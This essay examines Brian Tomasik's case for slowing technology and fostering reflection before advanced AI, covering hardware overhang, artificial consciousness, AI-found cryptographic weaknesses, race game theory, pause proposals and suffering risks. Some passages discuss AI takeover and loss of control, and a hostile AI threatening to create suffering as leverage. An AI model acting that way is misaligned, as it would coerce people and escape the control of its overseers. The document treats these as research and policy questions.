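*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, considers the upheavals that a sudden leap in AI could bring and argues that people "cannot always" leave the handling of them to future AI systems. Some decisions, such as whether to race, have to be made before the AI that might have advised on them exists.

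AI advisers would also change Tomasik's argument about growth. In the toy model, wisdom that comes from better tools is part of *b*, the wisdom gained from each unit of technology, so slower growth doesn't produce more of it by the time AI arrives. As more wisdom comes from AI, there is less reason to slow growth in general and more reason to build the advisers first.

### Computer hardware

Tomasik thinks it is probably bad to accelerate computer hardware and artificial consciousness. His argument about hardware relies on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Faster computers may bring general AI sooner, which leaves less time for reflection and cooperation. They may let developers succeed by brute force, with systems they understand less well. They also reduce the resources a project needs, so more groups, including extreme ones, can join the race.

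Bostrom's other reason is the "computing overhang", which means more hardware than current AI software can use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program as good as a human researcher needs one unit of computing power. If someone writes it when the world has 10 units, 10 copies can run. If the world already has 10,000 units, 10,000 copies can run almost at once, before anyone has seen how 10 of them behave.

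Bostrom saw some benefits in better hardware. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for an online reading group on his book, notes that a faster jump makes it more likely that a single power ends up in control, which he counted as an advantage. Hardware also made the internet possible, and with it much of the discussion of AI risk, though he thought existing computers were probably good enough for that discussion. The guide reports Kenzi Amodei's objection that people in the 1800s could have said they had enough machines, and people in the 1960s that they had enough computing power, and both would have been wrong.

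Amodei's other objection is that waiting for AI may be riskier than Bostrom thought. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of any civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a star and such a civilisation must be extraordinarily hard. If that step is still ahead of us, it probably isn't a takeover by AI, because an AI that seized control would itself spread visibly. Other dangers would then be worse than they look. One reader replied that an AI might destroy its makers and then not spread. Another thought the known dangers were nowhere near deadly enough to be the hard step, which suggests that it is behind us. The argument shows that waiting carries some risk but doesn't establish how much.

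Tomasik's own reservation was that a detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer, though a brute-force AI, might be easier to control than one built from mathematical principles. Even minds that developers evolved by trial and error might resemble humans in important ways.

Bostrom and Tomasik were both partly right. Companies train today's leading models with enormous computing power and can't fully explain how they work, as Bostrom feared. But the models learn largely from human writing and resemble people in some respects, as Tomasik hoped. The fear that cheap hardware would let small groups compete has proved less accurate, at least for the most advanced models, where the leading companies spend sums that few others can match.

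The hardware overhang matters more now than in 2013 because so much hardware is already in place. Pausing AI research while factories kept producing chips would increase the overhang, since later software advances would have more machines to run on. Anyone who wants to slow AI without causing a larger jump afterwards has to slow hardware too.

### Artificial consciousness

Tomasik opposes speeding up research on artificial consciousness, partly because it would also speed up AI in general. He would also rather wait until society is more humane. As an example of what could go wrong, he imagines a violent video game whose makers advertise that the enemies are conscious.

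Steve Grand, who designed the artificial-life game *Creatures*, defended his attempts to build something with a very simple imagination. He said people bring too many assumptions and prejudices to natural creatures to ask hard questions about them. He argued that building an imagination is the only way to learn what it requires, and that it might lead people to rethink what it means to be alive.

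Tomasik thinks this resembles what Bostrom calls "second-guessing", the argument that it is better to start working on a technology while it is still weak, because people won't take its risks seriously until someone works on it. In the version for superintelligence that the philosopher Gregor Betz reconstructs in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An early effort takes longer to succeed because it starts from more primitive technology, so it gives society more time to prepare.

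Bostrom and Tomasik are both sceptical, because this kind of reasoning can justify either slowing a technology to allow time for thought or hurrying it so that people start thinking. Their objection is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Suppose an effort to build AI would take 20 years if it started in 2015, but only 10 if it started in 2030. The early start gives ten more years of serious preparation, but AI arrives five years sooner, in 2035 instead of 2040. Which is better depends on how much the world learns before it takes AI seriously. Tomasik believes that tolerance and institutions improve in the meantime, so he values the extra five years highly.

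Tomasik's better reply to Grand is that philosophers already have enough technical work on artificial consciousness to discuss. Even if it takes an alarming prototype to start a debate, the debate can continue without a steady supply of them.

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger went further and proposed a global moratorium, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Like Tomasik, Metzinger feared enormous suffering. The word "knowingly" is a problem because there is still no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. A company can build ever more capable systems for other purposes and say it had no reason to think they could feel anything.

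### Mathematics as a hard case

Tomasik guessed that popularising "pure" subjects such as mathematics, physics and ecology does more good than harm. He was less sure about computer science, neuroscience and AI. People learn from popular science what is coming, but it also draws some of them into research, which may produce discoveries faster than society can handle. Events in cryptography in 2026 offer a test of his view, though neither he nor his few respondents proposed it.

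Cryptography protects messages and payments with problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. For example, a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the result is very hard. benwr explains in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (2026) that there is basically no proof that any of these problems is hard. People rely on them because nobody has found an easy solution. Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026) that AI might find one.

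By then AI had already broken a proposed digital signature scheme, HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in the scheme. For the smallest test version, this cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of nearly 70 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from consideration as a US standard. This was a clear gain for defence, because the flaw was found before anyone depended on the scheme.

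On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. They are withholding their methods.

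So the label "pure" is a poor guide to safety. A theorem about numbers can be harmless for centuries and become dangerous once banks depend on nobody knowing it. Tomasik's guess about popularisation holds up better. These weaknesses were found by AI models, not by people drawn into mathematics by a television programme, and a few extra human recruits add less to the danger as AI does more of the research. The public also has more reason to understand the subject. The mathematician Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, calls it one of the more obscure corners of mathematics, though it protects every online payment.

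The case also shows that people can hold back one line of research while letting the rest of mathematics continue. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US government had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause AI research into cryptography, partly because it feared China might steal the work. A day later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* that, according to Reuters, all three had done so.

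The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, opposes slowing such research. She supports care over what researchers disclose and when, but argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to a few laboratories (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). HAWK supports her view about systems that nobody uses yet. But for systems already in use, even a short delay helps, because defenders need time to replace them. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have strong reasons to hurry, don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027.

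## Does every value system gain?

Tomasik calls greater reflection "positive-sum", meaning that it is a Pareto improvement, which makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. He claims that someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people and someone who mainly wants less suffering should both prefer a slower and more thoughtful world, because each can expect to get more of what they want. He doesn't expect people to adopt his values.

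### Why a bargain can beat a race

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups racing to build the first general AI, which will give the winner control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each group values winning at 100 and losing at 0. They are equally likely to win, so each has an expected value of 50.

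But suppose the ecologists care most about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals, and much less about the number of termites. The welfarists could offer to remove about 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, while keeping some of every species. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as total victory. Each group would then get about 60 for certain instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing, an improvement economists call a gain from trade.

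The bargain works because both groups have diminishing returns to control. Each would use its first share of power on what matters most to it, so the last share is worth much less. Tomasik also describes an agent with increasing returns, which values a brain made from an amount of matter M at M². If M is all the matter available, an even chance of getting it is worth M²/2 to this agent and a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4, so the agent would rather race. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

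Groups without diminishing returns can still trade if they need different things. In another of Tomasik's examples, one group wants planets rich in iron and the other wants stars for energy. Trade fails when two groups want exactly opposite things, but hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Tomasik compares suffering inside computer programs to pollution because both are by-products of something else. Suffering reducers could give up some stars and planets they might have won, and in return other groups would run slightly less efficient programs that don't suffer.

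These bargains favour the stronger side. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the welfarists can expect only 20 from a race. Tomasik applies the standard Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Both sides gain from this deal, with the welfarists getting about 34 and the ecologists about 88. The wild animals have no say in the bargain and benefit only if somebody with power cares about them.

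The harder problem is making the winner keep the bargain. Courts enforce contracts between companies, but nobody could enforce a promise against a group whose AI already controlled everything. Tomasik calls for urgent research on this problem. Extra time before AI is therefore a Pareto improvement only if the rivals use it to find a way to hold each other to the bargain.

### Is this naive?

Besides citing the founders of religions, Tomasik answers the charge of naivety by pointing out that ideas influence the voters and donors on whom politicians depend. His best evidence is in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), where he cites a history of the movement against nuclear weapons. According to that history, protests, including a June 1982 demonstration that was the largest in American history, helped turn Ronald Reagan from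 a hawk into a dove. Tomasik put the chance that people's actions will decide whether the world avoids an AI arms race at "definitely above 33%". That number is only his guess, but the Reagan case makes it believable that public opinion can soften an arms race.

Tomasik also admits that more reflection could make things worse. If the people pursuing fast breakthroughs keep going while everyone else slows down to think, the careful people are less likely to win. He therefore wants to avoid "selective reflectiveness" and to influence all parties in all countries. Liberal-arts education in a few rich democracies doesn't meet that condition.

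In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik considers what would happen if the United States slowed its technological growth and China did not. He says it could be slightly worse for China to control the future, because it cares less about animal welfare and has a more authoritarian government. But he guesses that this matters very little compared with how fast the world as a whole progresses. Most non-military technology spreads across borders, and China could reach America's level of humane concern within a few decades. The United States tends to lead in military technology, so slower American progress would put less pressure on other countries.

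The "few decades" are little comfort if AI arrives within a few years. His point about who sets the pace has lasted better, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, develop a similar one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.) They start with the payoffs that supporters of a race have in mind, and then revise them:

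| What a country does | Payoff if its rival holds back | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

The original numbers describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because haste raises the risk of war, misuse and loss of control. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because a small lead may not bring domination, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres.

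They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. With the revised numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on the further claim that holding back makes a rival more likely to do the same. If racing were certain to provoke the rival, its payoff would be 1, and holding back would be better as long as the rival had more than a one-in-three chance of also holding back. They warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, but the calculation shows how much the best choice depends on the rival's response. They also argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a true race, and that acting as if they were could start one.

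Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, are less hopeful. In their model for the research organisation RAND, countries may still race even when they think the dangers of haste outweigh the advantage of being first, although cooperation is then more stable. They expect the incentives to favour speed until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. This suggests a narrower goal than the general wisdom Tomasik favours. Chinese officials who have read widely in philosophy may still want to race, but they would have a reason to negotiate if they were sure that American officials feared the risks as much as they did.

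More time could also be dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI when nobody is sure how far anyone has got and rivals may miscalculate. This is a good reason not to leave two suspicious governments guessing for twenty years, but inspections would reduce the uncertainty without speeding up AI development.

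Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue for developing AI slowly. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one replaces it. Legislatures and treaty negotiators can't simply double their speed to keep up.

### Governments, companies and a pause

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Tomasik thought governments were reasonably likely to end up controlling AI development, or at least to work closely with a company such as Google. He doubted that powerful militaries would leave such a threat in private hands indefinitely. He also thought a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" race among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to compromise.

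Companies lead AI development in 2026, so the world is closer to the case Tomasik thought worse, though governments could still step in. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect that under current conditions a private company will build superintelligence, possibly with government help, and that one to ten people might control it. They work at MIRI, the nonprofit whose research Tomasik recommended in 2013, and propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, potentially for decades.

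Their draft bans training any AI with more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Inspectors would watch any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research, because better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the threshold for monitoring.

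Scher and colleagues take selective reflectiveness as seriously as Tomasik does. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates make a one-sided pause look much riskier than it does in Tomasik's discussion of China.

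Tomasik acknowledges that the political will for an agreement to give up superintelligence doesn't exist yet. He quotes Ted Greenwood's 1986 finding that no arms-control agreement had stopped a technology that the United States both wanted and was able to develop. Bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers have succeeded, as Tomasik points out, but superintelligence would be a much larger prize to give up.

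Companies could agree on limits among themselves, but antitrust law might prevent this. Tomasik noted in 2013 that such laws deliberately keep companies competing, because competition hurts companies but helps their customers. A race to build unsafe AI would hurt customers too, so a court would need a way to distinguish an agreement to be careful from an agreement to offer less for the same price.

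### When more wisdom leaves someone worse off

Tomasik adds two caveats of his own. One is that people can gain resources and still get less of what they want. He imagines an Earth with only two Stone Age tribes, one that loves nature as it is and one that wants to develop the land. While both remain ignorant, the nature lovers get their way by default. If both become wiser, development becomes possible, so the nature lovers can expect to be worse off even if they gain more wisdom than their rivals.

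Tomasik replies that wisdom also helps the tribes agree. They might settle on modest development with safeguards for nature, whereas without wisdom the developers might start a war and win everything.

This reply works only if development is coming anyway. In the earlier example, the nature lovers have 100 while everyone is ignorant, 50 if they fight an even war over development, and 60 if they compromise. Wisdom takes them from 50 to 60, but not back to 100. Tomasik's claim about AI has the same limit. A careful and cooperative future may be better for almost everybody than a reckless race, but it may be much worse than a world where nobody ever builds advanced AI for someone who dreads what humanity would do with it.

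Tomasik's other caveat is that some projects depend on the absolute number of supporters rather than their share. His example is disaster shelters, which would help a few people survive a catastrophe and rebuild. In an election, by contrast, doubling the number of voters on both sides doesn't change the result. Many altruists support the shelters because they want humanity to spread through space. Suffering reducers like Tomasik probably oppose them, because the shelters make that spread more likely without making people more humane.

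Suppose ten people support building shelters, one opposes it, and the number of shelters built is proportional to the difference, which is 9. If education multiplies both groups by a hundred, there are 1,000 supporters and 100 opponents, a difference of 900. The ratio of supporters to opponents is unchanged, but people build a hundred times as many shelters.

By Tomasik's own reasoning, the two groups could now strike a deal. The 100 opponents might stop campaigning if the 1,000 supporters also funded research on preventing suffering in future computers. But the terms of a deal depend on each side's power, and opponents who are outnumbered 1,000 to 100 can't demand much.

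### The change of mind in 2015

Tomasik hoped there weren't many exceptions like the shelters, but he had already found a large one. In 2013 he thought that even someone who cared only about suffering might want to prevent pandemics and nuclear wars, because most such disasters would leave survivors who would be more likely to fight, race to build AI and refuse to compromise. In a note dated 20 July 2015, he wrote that he had become less hopeful about this argument. He thought the chance that some disasters, such as the malicious use of biotechnology, would kill everyone was significant compared with the chance that they would only cause chaos. He no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks other than AI.

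Whether preventing a disaster reduces expected suffering can depend on how likely the disaster is to kill everyone, as an invented example shows. Suppose the expected suffering in the long-run future is 100 without a disaster. A disaster either kills everyone, which leaves none of that suffering, or leaves a harsher civilisation with 110. If 5% of such disasters kill everyone, the average after a disaster is 104.5, so preventing one reduces expected suffering. If 20% kill everyone, the average is 88, so preventing one increases it. The threshold is about 9%. Nobody knows the true figures, and this calculation leaves out the suffering of the disaster's own victims.

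Most people would reject any morality that counts human extinction as an improvement. But Tomasik wrote in the same essay that suffering reducers should never support catastrophes, because so many other people care deeply about preventing them, and should look for projects that everyone can accept. He also made an exception for extinction caused by AI. An AI that killed everyone would probably still spread through space and cause suffering there, so he had a reason to prevent it.

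The note seriously weakens the claim that everybody gains. Preventing engineered pandemics is one of the first things a wiser society would probably spend more on, and it is a priority for many of the effective altruists whose movement Tomasik wanted to expand. By his own values, that spending had become doubtful at best. Suffering reducers then gain from general wisdom only if calmer AI development helps them more than humanity's better chance of survival hurts them. Tomasik last updated his main essay five months after the note, but it still mentions only the shelters and never makes this comparison.

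### Projects that both sides can support

Sotala and Gloor, also at the Foundational Research Institute, took a more selective approach in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one that could bring far more severe suffering than Earth has ever seen. They argue that s-risks are worth avoiding under nearly all plausible value systems, though these systems differ on whether greater happiness could justify the suffering. Classical utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering equally, might accept a great deal of suffering for the sake of even more happiness, while people who think no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not.

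Sotala and Gloor therefore suggest that everyone concentrate on projects that reduce extinction risk, s-risks, or both, without increasing either. This test is better than asking whether a project makes the world wiser, because it can distinguish between two projects that a wiser world would support. Reducing AI arms races easily passes the test, but preventing engineered pandemics might not, on Tomasik's view in 2015.

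They also recommend work on AI alignment, which means making AI pursue what people want, but the case for this is less straightforward for people focused on reducing suffering. An AI with almost the right goals could be worse than one with alien goals. If an AI had a full description of what humans value and tried to maximise it, a small error that reversed the sign of this goal would make the AI pursue the opposite, which might mean enormous suffering.

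Sotala and Gloor therefore favour safeguards for when alignment fails. One is a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main goal doesn't meet certain safety criteria. The fallback shouldn't be "reduce suffering", because a hostile AI could then threaten to create suffering to get its way. Another, which they take from Yudkowsky, is never to give an AI a complete description of human values, so that a reversed sign in its goal can't direct it towards the worst outcomes.

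People who hope for a magnificent future should want these safeguards too, though some may resent the effort they take from making that future as good as possible. Tomasik had already suggested that suffering reducers could accept space settlement in return. He has serious reservations about it, but in 2013 he said he was willing to let others pursue that dream and hoped they would consider safeguards against suffering.
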